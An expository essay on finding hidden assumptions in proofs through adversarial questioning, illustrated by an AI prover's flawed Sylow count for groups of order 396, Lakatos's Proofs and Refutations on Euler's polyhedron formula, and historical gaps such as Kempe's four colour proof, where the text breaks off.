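# Adversarial dialogue as a way to find hidden assumptions in AI-generated proofs

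## What a hidden assumption in a proof is, and how questioning brings it out

A mathematical proof is an argument meant to show that a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. A hidden assumption is a condition that the argument needs but neither states nor proves. Adversarial dialogue is one way to look for hidden assumptions. A challenger repeatedly disputes steps of the proof, and the proof's author has to justify, repair or withdraw each disputed step. The challenger may be a person or an AI model directed by a person.

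The method matters more now that machines write proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two AI systems that each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard undergraduate contest, and one has also settled open research conjectures. Those systems work in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose still needs a competent reader. In *FATE*, a set of algebra test problems, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of checking as slow, error-prone and dependent on a small number of experts.

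### Why written proofs leave steps out

*Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) defines a formal proof as a finite sequence of sentences in a formal language, each of them an axiom, an assumption, or a consequence of earlier sentences by a rule of inference. Checking one is purely mechanical, but formal proofs are extremely long and often give a mathematician little insight, so people publish prose mixed with symbols instead. Such a proof counts as complete when a mathematician with the standard background who reads it knows how to prove the statements it lists.

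Completeness of this sort depends on the reader. In the traditional style, according to *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network* (2018), an author may leave assumptions unstated and gaps open, and expects the reader to supply what is missing. Philosophers disagree about what the reader is doing when they supply it. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) describes a "standard view" that a written proof is an incomplete version of a formal one, and contrasts it with Yehuda Rav's position that a proof has a meaning that no string of formal symbols carries. If the standard view is right, a hidden assumption is a missing line, and anyone who expands the text far enough will find it. Rav's position allows for a more awkward case, where the assumption is part of an understanding of the subject that author and reader share.

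Most omissions in proofs do no harm. As *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) recounts, the philosopher Don Fallis distinguished steps that an author has worked through but left out because the intended audience can do without them from steps that nobody has checked. Fallis separated both from real failures, where the conclusion does not follow in the way the author had in mind, and pointed to accepted proofs with steps that no mathematician had ever verified. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers, and found that mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose and that refereeing limits the number of certain kinds of gaps. Andersen concluded that the steps nobody has verified are perhaps not few but "quite innocent".

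In a written proof, a harmless omission looks the same as one that invalidates the proof, and the word "clearly" may stand in for the missing step in either case. A reader who cannot fill in the step alone has to ask for its justification.

### Four kinds of fault

An answer can turn up any of four faults, which need different repairs.

- A false step asserts something untrue. Example: "a² = b², so a = b", which fails for a = 1 and b = −1.
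- An unjustified step may well be true, but nothing in the proof shows that it is. Example: dividing both sides of an equation by sin(π/7) without showing that sin(π/7) is not zero.
- An unstated hypothesis is a condition missing from the theorem itself. Example: "if a + √b = 2 + √22, then a = 2 and b = 22", which holds for whole numbers but not for real numbers, since a = 0 and b = (2 + √22)² also fit.
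- A proof of a different statement may be flawless and still miss its target. Example: promising infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3 and proving that there are infinitely many odd primes.

The sin(π/7) and √22 examples come from *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025), which treats them as leaps that people make easily but proof software does not. People find the √22 leap easy because they assume, without being told, that a and b are whole numbers.

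Mathematicians call an unjustified step a gap, whether or not the step is true. Closing a gap requires more proof, while an unstated hypothesis requires a change to the theorem, which is false or unproved without that hypothesis. When a challenger first uncovers a hidden assumption, often nobody knows which of the two it is until someone tries to prove it from the theorem's stated hypotheses.

### A count that goes wrong

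The next example needs a little algebra. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations and reflections that carry a regular hexagon onto itself. Its order is the number of operations in it, including the identity, which changes nothing. A subgroup is a group contained in it. A subgroup is normal if one can divide the larger group by it and get another group. A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the identity alone. Simple groups are to groups roughly what primes are to whole numbers.

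For a prime p, a Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose order is the highest power of p that divides the order of the group. Since 396 = 4 × 9 × 11, a group of order 396 has Sylow subgroups with 4, 9 and 11 elements. By Sylow's theorem, the number of Sylow 11-subgroups must divide 36 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 11, so it is 1 or 12. By the same theorem, there are 1, 4 or 22 Sylow 3-subgroups, and 1, 3, 9, 11, 33 or 99 Sylow 2-subgroups. If a group has only one Sylow p-subgroup, that subgroup is normal, so a simple group of order 396 must have more than one for each of the primes 2, 3 and 11.

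Jiang and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to prove that no group of order 396 is simple. For the case with 99 Sylow 2-subgroups, the model counted non-identity elements. Twelve subgroups with 10 each give 120, 22 with 8 each give 176, and 99 with 3 each give 297. The total, 593, exceeds the group's 396 elements, so the model declared a contradiction. The count is valid only if distinct Sylow subgroups share nothing except the identity, which the model never proved. If they share other elements, the count includes those elements more than once. Jiang and colleagues class the omission as a gap and call the missing argument a difficult and key part of the problem.

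DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is well behind current systems, and its mistake is useful here only because the whole argument fits on one line. People make this mistake too. In the Physics Forums thread *Is G simple?*, someone replied to a similar count by pointing out that the intersections of Sylow subgroups can vary in size.

### A constructed dialogue

The dialogue below is constructed. The author in it is imaginary and defends the model's count.

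The challenger starts with the sum. "Where did you prove that two different Sylow subgroups have only the identity in common?" The author replies that this is a standard consequence of Lagrange's theorem, which says that the order of a subgroup divides the order of the group. "Under what conditions?" the challenger asks. The author looks up the lemma and finds that it concerns subgroups of prime order. Two different subgroups of order 11 share only the identity, because the order of their overlap divides 11 and is not 11, so the count of 120 is still correct. But two different subgroups of order 9 might share 3 elements, and two of order 4 might share 2.

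"You say they might," the author replies, "but do they ever?" The challenger offers S3 × Z2, a group of order 12 that combines the six rearrangements of three objects with a two-way switch. It has three Sylow 2-subgroups, each of order 4. "Your method counts nine non-identity elements in these subgroups, but there are only seven."

The author objects that this group is not simple, while the one in the theorem is. "Then where did you use simplicity?" asks the challenger. The author rereads the proof and admits using it only to rule out a single Sylow subgroup for each prime, not to determine how the subgroups overlap. The challenger then looks for a group that need not be simple but still has order 396 and exactly 99 Sylow 2-subgroups. The symmetries of a regular polygon with 198 sides form such a group. Its Sylow 2-subgroups all contain the half-turn, and together they have 199 non-identity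 elements, compared with the proof's count of 297.

"Even if nothing overlaps," the challenger adds, "suppose there are 33 Sylow 2-subgroups instead of 99." The sum becomes 120 + 176 + 99 = 395, and the identity brings it to 396. This removes the contradiction, so the author withdraws the count.

Anyone can check the seven elements by hand. Conrad's *Groups of Order 12* explains that S3 × Z2 is isomorphic to the symmetry group of the hexagon, and Conrad's *The Sylow Theorems* lists its three Sylow 2-subgroups. Each consists of the identity, the half-turn and two reflections, so together they contain one half-turn and six reflections. The lemma about prime order is in Conrad's *Consequences of the Sylow Theorems*.

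### The theorem survives by another route

No group of order 396 is simple, and the author can respond with a proof that avoids this kind of counting. Suppose such a simple group exists. It has 12 Sylow 11-subgroups. By another part of Sylow's theorem, this number equals 396 divided by the order of the normaliser, the subgroup of elements that leave a given Sylow 11-subgroup in place, so the normaliser has order 33. Every group of order 33 is cyclic, meaning that a single element generates it, so the original group contains an element of order 33, which takes 33 applications to return to the identity.

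The group also permutes its 12 Sylow 11-subgroups. The elements that move none of them form a normal subgroup. This subgroup is not the whole group, because the group can carry any of the 12 to any other, so by simplicity it contains only the identity. Different elements therefore give different permutations of the 12 (algebraists say that the group acts faithfully), and the element of order 33 gives a permutation that must be repeated 33 times before everything returns to its place. The number of repetitions a permutation needs is the least common multiple of its cycle lengths. For that number to be 33, the permutation must have either a cycle with a length divisible by 33, or one cycle with a length divisible by 11 and another with a length divisible by 3. Either case requires at least 14 objects, and there are only 12.

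This replaces the old argument rather than repairing it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) proposes a test that distinguishes the two. The checker tries to break each step into smaller ones that reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, and treats a step as suspect if this can't be done. The counting argument fails that test even though the theorem is true. An author who wants to keep a counting argument has to treat overlap as a separate case, as Aryaman Maithani does in an online proof about groups of order 144. If the 16 Sylow 3-subgroups there intersect only in the identity, counting completes the proof. If two of them share 3 elements, the proof uses a separate argument about their intersection.

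The challenger could not have produced a simple group of order 396 with overlapping Sylow subgroups, because no simple group of order 396 exists. Any example had to violate one of the theorem's hypotheses, so the author could always reply that it was irrelevant. The same difficulty arises with many proofs by contradiction. S3 × Z2 is a local counterexample, which means it breaks a step of the proof but doesn't refute the theorem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos named the ways mathematicians respond to such cases. The example counted against the author because the challenger then asked where the proof used simplicity.

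### The challenger's moves

The challenger made five moves, and they differ in what they cost and what they can catch.

- Ask for a justification. This works on any step and requires no idea of what is wrong. It is also the easiest move to deflect, since an author can answer with a citation that sounds right.
- Ask for a cited theorem's conditions. This deals with the deflection. The lemma in the dialogue is correct, and it covers one of the three numbers in the sum.
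- Try extreme cases: the smallest example, the most ordinary one, the value at which an inequality only just holds. Conrad gives a count which seems to show that every group of order 42 has 21 Sylow 2-subgroups. The cyclic group of order 42 has one. That settles that the argument is wrong before anyone has found the error, which is the unnoticed premise that every element has order 1, 2, 3 or 7.
- Ask where each hypothesis is used. If the proof never uses one, either the theorem holds more widely than its author claimed or a step is missing.
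- Drop a hypothesis and run the argument again. If it now yields something false, as with the 198-sided polygon, then the missing hypothesis has to do some work that the proof does not show.

These moves test whether a proof's steps hold, so they may not expose a proof that is valid but proves a different statement from the one claimed. The challenger catches that fault by comparing the proof's last line with the claim.

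### What "reliably" would have to mean

The dialogue went well because the challenger already knew where the problem was. To call the method reliable, we would need to know the following about challengers without that knowledge: what share of the real gaps they find, how often they raise false alarms, how much expert time they use, and what we can conclude when they find nothing.

Measuring what share of a proof's gaps a challenger finds requires a list of those gaps, and people draw up such lists differently. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into formal language and marks 17 gaps in Euclid's own reasoning in Book III. One is in Proposition 35, about two chords that cross inside a circle. Euclid treats the case where both chords pass through the centre and the case where neither does, but omits the case where exactly one does. The paper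 notes that what truly counts as a gap is subjective and that these 17 are the ones the researchers judged to be gaps. A stricter reader would list more gaps, and the same challenger would then have found a smaller share of them.

A false alarm is an objection to a sound step. Someone who attacked all three numbers in the order-396 count would be right about 176 and 297 but wrong about 120. False alarms waste time, and they can do more harm if the author gives in and abandons a correct step. Expert time also limits how far the questioning can go. Asking "why?" is quick, but an expert has to read and judge each answer. Asking it of every step, and then of every step in every answer, would amount to demanding something close to a formal proof. In practice, much of the challenger's skill is in choosing which steps to question.

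A proof that survives questioning is more likely to be sound if it came from a model that is usually right. Jiang and colleagues had experts grade the written arguments that models produced on the way to formal proofs. On the hardest 100 problems, the experts judged 9 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's arguments correct. If a challenger exposed four in five of the faulty arguments (an invented figure) and never rejected a sound one, about 18 of the 91 faulty arguments would survive alongside the 9 sound ones, so two thirds of the survivors would be faulty. On an easier set, the same experts judged 71 of 100 arguments by another model, DeepSeek-R1, correct. There the same challenger would let through about 6 faulty arguments alongside the 71 sound ones, or one in thirteen. A second round of questions would cut the 18 to about 4 if its misses were independent of the first round's. But a challenger who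 does not know that subgroups of order 4 can overlap will miss an error that depends on this fact in both rounds.

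## Lakatos on what mathematicians do when a counterexample appears

In the constructed dialogue about groups of order 396, the author withdrew the faulty count after seeing where it broke. Authors can respond to a counterexample in other ways, some of which save the theorem without revealing the hidden assumption. The best-known account of these responses is by the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974). He fled Hungary in 1956 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Imre Lakatos*, became Professor of Logic at the London School of Economics.

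In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) and the articles that followed it, Lakatos presents his account as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. A teacher offers a proof, and pupils named after Greek letters attack or defend it. Many of their lines paraphrase real mathematicians, and Lakatos gives the actual history in the footnotes.

### A formula and its proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Let V, E and F be the numbers of its corners (vertices), edges and faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F always seemed to equal 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

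The class discusses a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which Lakatos dates to 1811. The proof treats the polyhedron as a hollow shell of thin rubber.

1. Flattening: cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a board without tearing it. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Triangulating: draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
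3. Removing: take the triangles away one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total does not change in either case.

A single triangle remains at the end, for which V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total was therefore 1 after the flattening and 2 for the original polyhedron.

Three pupils doubt the three steps before anyone has a counterexample, and the teacher admits to being unsure of every step. The step of removing triangles fails first. The flattened cube has ten triangles, and taking one from the middle removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the total drops by 1. The teacher then restricts the step to boundary triangles. A pupil finds an order in which taking the eighth boundary triangle removes two edges but no vertex, and leaves two separate triangles. The teacher then claims only that some safe order exists.

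The cube still satisfies the formula, so these are objections to the proof, not the theorem. The last claim also turned out to be true. Cauchy had thought it trivial, and David Hilbert and Stefan Cohn-Vossen called it easy to see in 1932, but Lakatos credits the first proof to H. Reichardt in 1941. In a version of the argument on the Geometry Junkyard, a geometry website, at least two of the boundary triangles are safe to remove if one can travel between any two interior points of the network without touching its outer boundary. A proof therefore closed the gap left by the hidden assumption in the removing step, while the assumptions behind the other two steps belong in the theorem as conditions.

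### Shapes for which the formula fails

| Shape | V | E | F | V − E + F | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | none, if the triangles come off in a safe order |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | flattening |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | flattening |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | flattening |
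| Crested cube (a small cube on top of a larger one) | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | triangulating |

The hollow cube has two separate surfaces. Cutting a face out of one leaves the other closed, and nobody can stretch a closed surface flat without tearing it. The two tetrahedra, which are pyramids with triangular bases, have the same problem, since opening one leaves the other closed. The picture frame has a tunnel through it, which remains after a face is removed. A rubber frame pumped full of air would become a ring, not a ball as a rubber cube would.

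The crested cube would also become a ball, so it passes the flattening step. The proof fails at the top face of the larger cube, which forms a square ring around the base of the smaller one. A diagonal drawn from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge does not cut the ring in two. It adds an edge without adding a face, so the total falls by 1, but Cauchy's argument requires the total to stay the same at this step.

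A small change to the picture frame shows why it is worth checking a proof's steps as well as its conclusion. Without the mitre joints, the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The formula holds for this frame, although the flattening and triangulating steps both fail. The two errors cancel, so a challenger who tested only the formula would find nothing wrong.

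Besides local counterexamples such as S3 × Z2, which break a step of the proof, Lakatos describes global counterexamples, which break the theorem itself. The triangle in the middle of the cube's network is local only, as is the frame without mitre joints. The four exceptions in the table are both local and global, because the formula would hold for any shape for which every step of the proof worked. A challenger with a global counterexample can therefore run the proof on it to find the step that fails. If every listed step appears to work, the proof depends on something that nobody has written down.

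### Saving the formula without opening the proof

The simplest response is surrender. A pupil called Gamma says that one counterexample refutes the theorem as effectively as ten, and that the class should scrap both the theorem and its proof. Surrender is honest, but nobody learns which assumption failed, and the class loses a formula that holds for many shapes.

Another pupil, Delta, answers that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. Delta defines a polyhedron as a surface made of polygons, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. The joined tetrahedra have one connected surface, but four faces meet at the edge they share, so Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. To exclude the picture frame, Delta also requires that through every point in space, some plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. The frame fails this condition because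 every plane through a point in its tunnel cuts it in two polygons.

Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and he took several of the definitions from real papers. Ernest de Jonquières proposed the one about planes in 1890, and Lakatos observes that it also excludes some ball-like shapes with dents in them. Monster-barring moves the hidden assumption into the definition of a word. The theorem is still stated as "all polyhedra satisfy V − E + F = 2", but a later reader can't tell why the definition contains an odd clause. Lakatos found this in modern textbooks, which repeat a cumbersome definition that August Möbius published in 1865 without mentioning the shapes it was meant to exclude. At the extreme, Richard Baltzer in effect suggested in 1860 that a polyhedron be defined as any system of polygons that satisfies the formula. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples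 in Proofs and Refutations*, point out that the theorem then becomes trivially true and explains nothing.

An author who redefines a term usually claims to have meant the narrower sense all along. Downing, in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, records the obvious retort, which is to ask why the author didn't give that definition at the start. Sometimes the author has a good answer, since authors do rely on conventions in their field. A challenger can test the claim by asking which step of the proof uses the new clause, which Delta never identifies in Lakatos's dialogue.

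A third pupil, Beta, accepts the counterexamples as genuine polyhedra and restricts the theorem to exclude them. Lakatos calls this exception-barring, and it comes in two versions. In the piecemeal version, Beta excludes each kind of exception as it turns up, until the theorem covers only polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". The crested cube has none of these but is still a counterexample. Simon Lhuilier, who published the hollow cube in 1812–13, and the journal's editor, Joseph Gergonne, both seem to have believed that Lhuilier's list of exceptions was complete. It omitted the joined tetrahedra, which Hessel noticed twenty years later.

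In the other version, strategic withdrawal, Beta retreats to a class of shapes that looks safe, the convex polyhedra, which have no dents, holes or hollows. The formula holds for all of them. But it also holds for many other shapes, such as a cube whose top face has been replaced by an inverted pyramid (9 − 16 + 9 = 2), and Cauchy's proof makes no direct use of convexity. Beta now has a true theorem but still cannot explain why the picture frame is an exception. Lakatos allows that careful mathematicians sometimes start from a safe class and then check whether the proof uses each of its conditions, in order to find the real assumption.

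The pupil Rho keeps both the theorem and the definition unchanged and reinterprets the counterexample, a move Lakatos calls monster-adjustment. Rho's example is the "urchin", a spiky solid that Johannes Kepler described. Seen as 12 star-shaped faces that pass through one another, it has 12 vertices and 30 edges, so V − E + F is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Rho says the faces are really the 60 small triangles visible from outside, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Louis Poinsot stated in 1809 that the urchin broke the formula, but in 1858 he stated that the formula held for star-shaped polyhedra too.

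The crested cube can be adjusted in the same way. Two "hidden" edges drawn across the ring divide it into two ordinary faces, and the count becomes 16 − 26 + 12 = 2. In 1863 Ludwig Matthiessen claimed that hidden edges and faces could account for every exception. The theorem then depends on the assumption that no face is ring-shaped, but Matthiessen never stated this as a condition and instead redrew each shape that violated it. Hessel had already put such lines to better use in 1832, when he drew them to show a similar shape that obeyed the formula and so help explain why the original did not.

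### Writing the broken step into the theorem

The teacher's own method, lemma-incorporation, starts by finding the lemma, or intermediate statement in the proof, that the counterexample breaks. The picture frame breaks the flattening step, so the teacher calls a polyhedron simple if it can be stretched flat once a face has been removed, and restricts the theorem to simple polyhedra. This restriction also excludes the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra without anyone having to list them as exceptions.

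The crested cube is simple, so it refutes the new theorem. The teacher goes back to the proof and this time finds the fault in the triangulating step. Beta suggests allowing only polyhedra with triangular faces, but that would exclude the ordinary cube. The step relied on the assumption that any diagonal drawn across a face cuts it in two. The teacher calls faces with this property simply connected and makes it the second condition. The theorem now says that every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected satisfies V − E + F = 2.

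The removal step does not need its own condition, because a pupil can prove that a safe order exists whenever the polyhedron is simple. One pupil wants to turn every step into a condition, but another replies that they would then have to include trivial facts of arithmetic too. The class agrees to add only assumptions that it cannot prove from what it already has.

*Euler's theorem under the microscope* objects that requiring a polyhedron that can be stretched flat makes the argument nearly circular. But whether a rubber surface can be stretched flat doesn't depend on how many vertices and edges someone has drawn on it, so the theorem still connects two different facts. The objection would be fair against a definition that mentions the formula, as Baltzer's did. The condition does make the theorem harder to apply, since a user has to check it for each new shape.

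A plain cylinder is a stranger counterexample to the improved theorem. It has three faces (top, bottom and side), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F is 1 instead of 2. Yet it meets both of the theorem's conditions. It meets the first because, with the top removed, the rest can be stretched flat. The second, that every diagonal cuts its face in two, holds vacuously, because a diagonal joins two vertices and the cylinder has none. The cylinder is therefore a global counterexample but not a local one. It contradicts the theorem without contradicting any of the listed steps, so the list is missing something.

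Alpha, who had mocked Delta's shifting definitions, now says that the proof always assumed that each face has at least one diagonal, and that this was too obvious to state. Gamma replies that nobody assumed this until the cylinder appeared. The class can check whether the argument requires the condition, even though there may be no fact about what Alpha had in mind. The argument does require it, because a circular face has no diagonals to divide it into triangles, so the step that removes triangles has nothing to start from.

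This check also prevents arbitrary repairs. Gamma says that any condition will do as long as the counterexample violates it. Another pupil, Lambda, points out that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then be an acceptable way to exclude the cylinder. Such a made-up condition is no better than monster-barring. The added condition has to be one that the proof's reasoning uses.

### Cauchy's theorem on limits

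Lakatos's second case comes from analysis, the part of mathematics that deals with limits. Roughly, a function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. In 1821 Cauchy stated that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is also continuous.

Some Fourier series, which are infinite sums of sines and cosines, are exceptions. In the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …, every term is continuous, but the sum jumps at π. Between −π and π the terms add up to x/2, so the sum approaches π/2 as x rises to π. At π itself every term is zero, so the sum is 0. Just beyond π, it is about −π/2.

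To see what goes wrong, let s(x) be the full sum, sₙ(x) the sum of the first n terms and rₙ(x) the remainder. The aim is to show that s(x) and s(y) are close whenever x and y are close. The difference between them is at most

|sₙ(x) − sₙ(y)| + |rₙ(x)| + |rₙ(y)|.

Because the series converges at x, the remainder rₙ(x) is small once n is large enough. With n fixed, sₙ is a sum of finitely many continuous functions, so |sₙ(x) − sₙ(y)| is small once y is close enough to x. The proof must also make rₙ(y) small. The series converges at y too, but this may require a larger n than at x, and n is already fixed. The proof works only if a single n makes the remainder small at every nearby point. Mathematicians later named this condition uniform convergence.

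The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1, illustrate the problem. They approach 0 at every x below 1 but always equal 1 at x = 1, so their limit has a jump. xⁿ first falls below 0.1 at n = 22 when x = 0.9, at n = 230 when x = 0.99, and at n = 2,302 when x = 0.999. However large n is, xⁿ is still above 0.1 for some x below 1.

In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel criticised careless generalisations and restricted himself to power series, which are sums of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on. Lakatos treats this as exception-barring, because Abel limited himself to a safe class of series without finding the faulty step in the proof. Philipp Seidel re-examined Cauchy's proof in 1847, and Lakatos credits him with what seems to be the first statement of the rule behind lemma-incorporation. On Lakatos's reading, neither Cauchy nor Abel saw that an exception to a theorem was a reason to re-examine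 its proof.

Some historians argue that Cauchy understood convergence in a stronger sense than the modern one, and that the theorem is correct in that sense. Like the disagreement about polyhedra, this one is about what a word means. If Cauchy's meaning already included the condition, the assumption was hidden only from later readers. A contemporary could have found out by asking Cauchy what "convergent" meant at a point that moves as n grows.

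### Rules and programs

Lakatos condensed the method into five rules, which amount to instructions for a dialogue.

- Try to prove the conjecture and to refute it. List the non-trivial steps of the proof and look for counterexamples to each of them as well as to the conjecture.
- If a counterexample breaks the theorem, find a step that it also breaks and add that step as a condition. Do not dismiss the counterexample as a monster.
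- If a counterexample breaks a step, check whether it breaks the theorem too.
- If it breaks only the step, try to replace the step with one that survives.
- Whatever kind of counterexample turns up, look for a deeper theorem that it no longer contradicts.

The fourth rule keeps the theorem from becoming narrower. If the class had responded to the triangle in the middle of the network by making the original removal step a condition of the theorem, the theorem would have applied only to the tetrahedron.

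The philosopher of mathematics David Corfield later summarised Lakatos's method in seven steps, which Başkent (2025) reproduces in *Proofs and Refutations, Non-classically and Game Theoretically*. Two of the steps extend the search beyond the original proof. After finding the faulty assumption, mathematicians look for it in the proofs of other theorems and recheck results that relied on the refuted version. This gives a challenger an easy way to look for further objections, because an author who missed a condition once may well have missed it elsewhere.

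Alison Pease and colleagues turned the responses Lakatos described into algorithms. They gave several copies of a conjecture-making program different sets of examples, so that a pattern that held for one copy's examples could fail for another's. The copies exchanged conjectures and counterexamples, and proposed changes. FRDCSA's *HRLPlus*, a page about a program of this kind, describes two of the methods. In piecemeal exclusion, the program looks for a property shared by the counterexamples and excludes everything that has it. In the other, it generalises from the examples that work and limits the conjecture to them.

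Applied to polyhedra, the first method might take the hollow cube and other shapes with cavities and produce "all polyhedra without cavities". The second might pick out convexity as a property shared by the cube, the pyramid and the prism. Neither method requires the program to look at a proof, so both may, like Beta's approach, produce a true restricted statement without explaining the flaw in the original argument. Lemma-incorporation is more demanding because the program would need a proof divided into steps and a way to test each step on the counterexample. The steps would also have to include the faulty assumption, but a hidden assumption is by definition absent from the written proof.

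Başkent proposes treating the classroom as a game in which pupils choose their moves in response to what others have done. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. But the pupils accept both a "proved" theorem and a counterexample to it, yet draw only a few sensible conclusions, so Başkent argues that a logic that tolerates contradictions describes their reasoning better. The analysis concerns how people can keep reasoning during a dispute and does not measure how many faults they find.

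### Whether mathematics works this way

In *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, Brendan Larvor describes a common complaint that no other theorem developed quite the way Euler's formula did. Larvor also reports that refutations are rare in the history of mathematics and almost non-existent in the twentieth century. The logician Solomon Feferman argued that Lakatos's pattern accounts for only part of how mathematics develops, and defended the logical analysis of finished theories, which Lakatos had belittled.

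Corfield's criticisms in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) are more specific. He argues that Lakatos does not explain how concepts can change once a theory has axioms, and that it is unclear how Lakatos's account applies to mathematics done before the 1840s, when Lakatos says the method was discovered. Corfield had taken part in long online discussions among mathematicians about generalised smooth spaces. He grants that Lakatos was right to draw attention to dialogue, but says that reading those discussions as proofs and refutations would not do them justice.

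Lakatos anticipated some of this. The teacher warns the class that proofs change theorems mainly in young, growing theories, and that in mature ones the final theorem may be the same as the original guess. In a later chapter, reprinted in *Proofs and Refutations* (2015), a pupil promises to define every term precisely and recast the polyhedron theorem in algebra. Alpha objects that the concepts in the algebra can still be stretched. This objection has some force, but it addresses a different question. Once the definitions are fixed, no counterexample can refute a valid derivation from them, though people can still dispute whether the definitions describe the polyhedra they started with.

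Larvor offers a different defence, that Lakatos is important because he directed philosophers' attention to how mathematicians choose and revise their ideas, whether or not theorems are often refuted. That may be enough for philosophy, but the rarity of refutations matters more to someone questioning a proof. In a subject like group theory, an author has little room for monster-barring, because everyone agrees on what a group is. A challenger there should expect to find mostly local counterexamples, as with the order-396 count, where the theorem was true and only the argument failed. Lakatos's distinction between local and global counterexamples applies to such cases better than his account of collapsing definitions does.

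The dialogue's historical accuracy is also in question. In *Kneebone and Lakatos*, Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg call it a rational reconstruction, which retells history as a series of changes made for good mathematical reasons. Its pupils represent, or perhaps caricature, historical positions. Lakatos joked that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions." Başkent quotes two critics of the reconstruction. Teun Koetsier called it highly counterfactual, and Ladislav Kvasz said that Lakatos had to leave out many episodes that did not fit the scheme.

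Bağçe and Başkent reply that Lakatos was interested in how theories change, not in precise history. But the order of events matters for judging whether questioning a proof exposes its assumptions. In the classroom, pupils doubt all three steps at once, and Alpha finds the picture frame by looking for a shape that cannot be stretched flat. According to Lakatos's footnotes, those doubts did not occur to Cauchy, Poinsot or many other excellent mathematicians. Lhuilier and Hessel got the idea of the hollow cube from seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in mineral collections. For decades mathematicians ignored the exceptions, changed definitions to exclude them, or listed them. Lakatos names J. C. Becker as the first to point out a hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof, in 1869, more than half a century after Lhuilier published a shape that violated it.

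Lakatos also has a pupil, Lambda, consider what happens when people doubt a step but find no counterexample. Lambda expects others to come to see the doubters as cranks and the proof as respectable: "Without refutations one cannot sustain suspicion." If Lambda is right, a challenger who can only say that a step looks doubtful will often lose the argument, even when the doubt is justified.

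## How long gaps survived in famous human proofs

Good mathematicians also accepted faulty proofs after the ones by Cauchy that Lakatos discusses. These later cases are observational evidence about how well people check proofs, because competent readers had a flawed argument in front of them and we often know who noticed the flaw, how, and how long it took.

| Result | Time until someone reported the fault | Who found it, and how | Fate of the result |
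|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem (1879) | 11 years | Percy Heawood drew a map on which one step fails | True, proved in 1976 |
| Dehn's lemma (1910) | about 19 years | Hellmuth Kneser rejected one paragraph of the proof while a paper of his that used the lemma was in press | True, proved in 1956 |
| A lemma by Spencer Bloch (1986) | short | Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof | True, with a new proof made public in 1993 |
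| A theorem by Kapranov and Voevodsky (1989) | 9 years, then 15 more before Voevodsky agreed | Carlos Simpson argued that the conclusion could not be true | False |
| A lemma by Voevodsky (1992–93) | 6 or 7 years | Voevodsky, while Pierre Deligne checked every step of his lectures | Replaced by a weaker lemma |
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (1993) | about two months | Nick Katz, by emailing questions to Wiles | True, completed in 1994 |

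### Two colour swaps that interfere

The four colour theorem says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a border always differ. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, a mathematician named Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it. Kempe won great acclaim, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow.

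Kempe first used Euler's formula to show that every map has a country, X, with at most five neighbours. He then set X aside, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and looked for a colour for X. If the neighbours use three colours or fewer, one is already free. If they use all four, Kempe tried to free one by swapping two colours in part of the map. The red and green countries, for example, form one or more connected regions. Swapping red and green throughout one of these regions never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour, because every country around the region is blue or yellow.

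The proof correctly handles the case where X has four neighbours, which in order around X are red A, blue B, green C and yellow D. If A and C lie in different red-green regions, swapping red and green in A's region turns A green and frees red for X. If they lie in the same region, a ring through that region and X separates B from D. B and D are then in different blue-yellow regions, so swapping blue and yellow in B's region turns B yellow and frees blue for X.

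Suppose X has five neighbours, with A red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue. In the hardest case, a red-yellow chain connects A to C and a red-green chain connects A to D. The first chain separates B from D, so swapping blue and green in the blue-green chain containing B turns B green without changing D. The second separates E from C, so swapping blue and yellow in the blue-yellow chain containing E turns E yellow without changing C. Kempe made both swaps to free blue for X.

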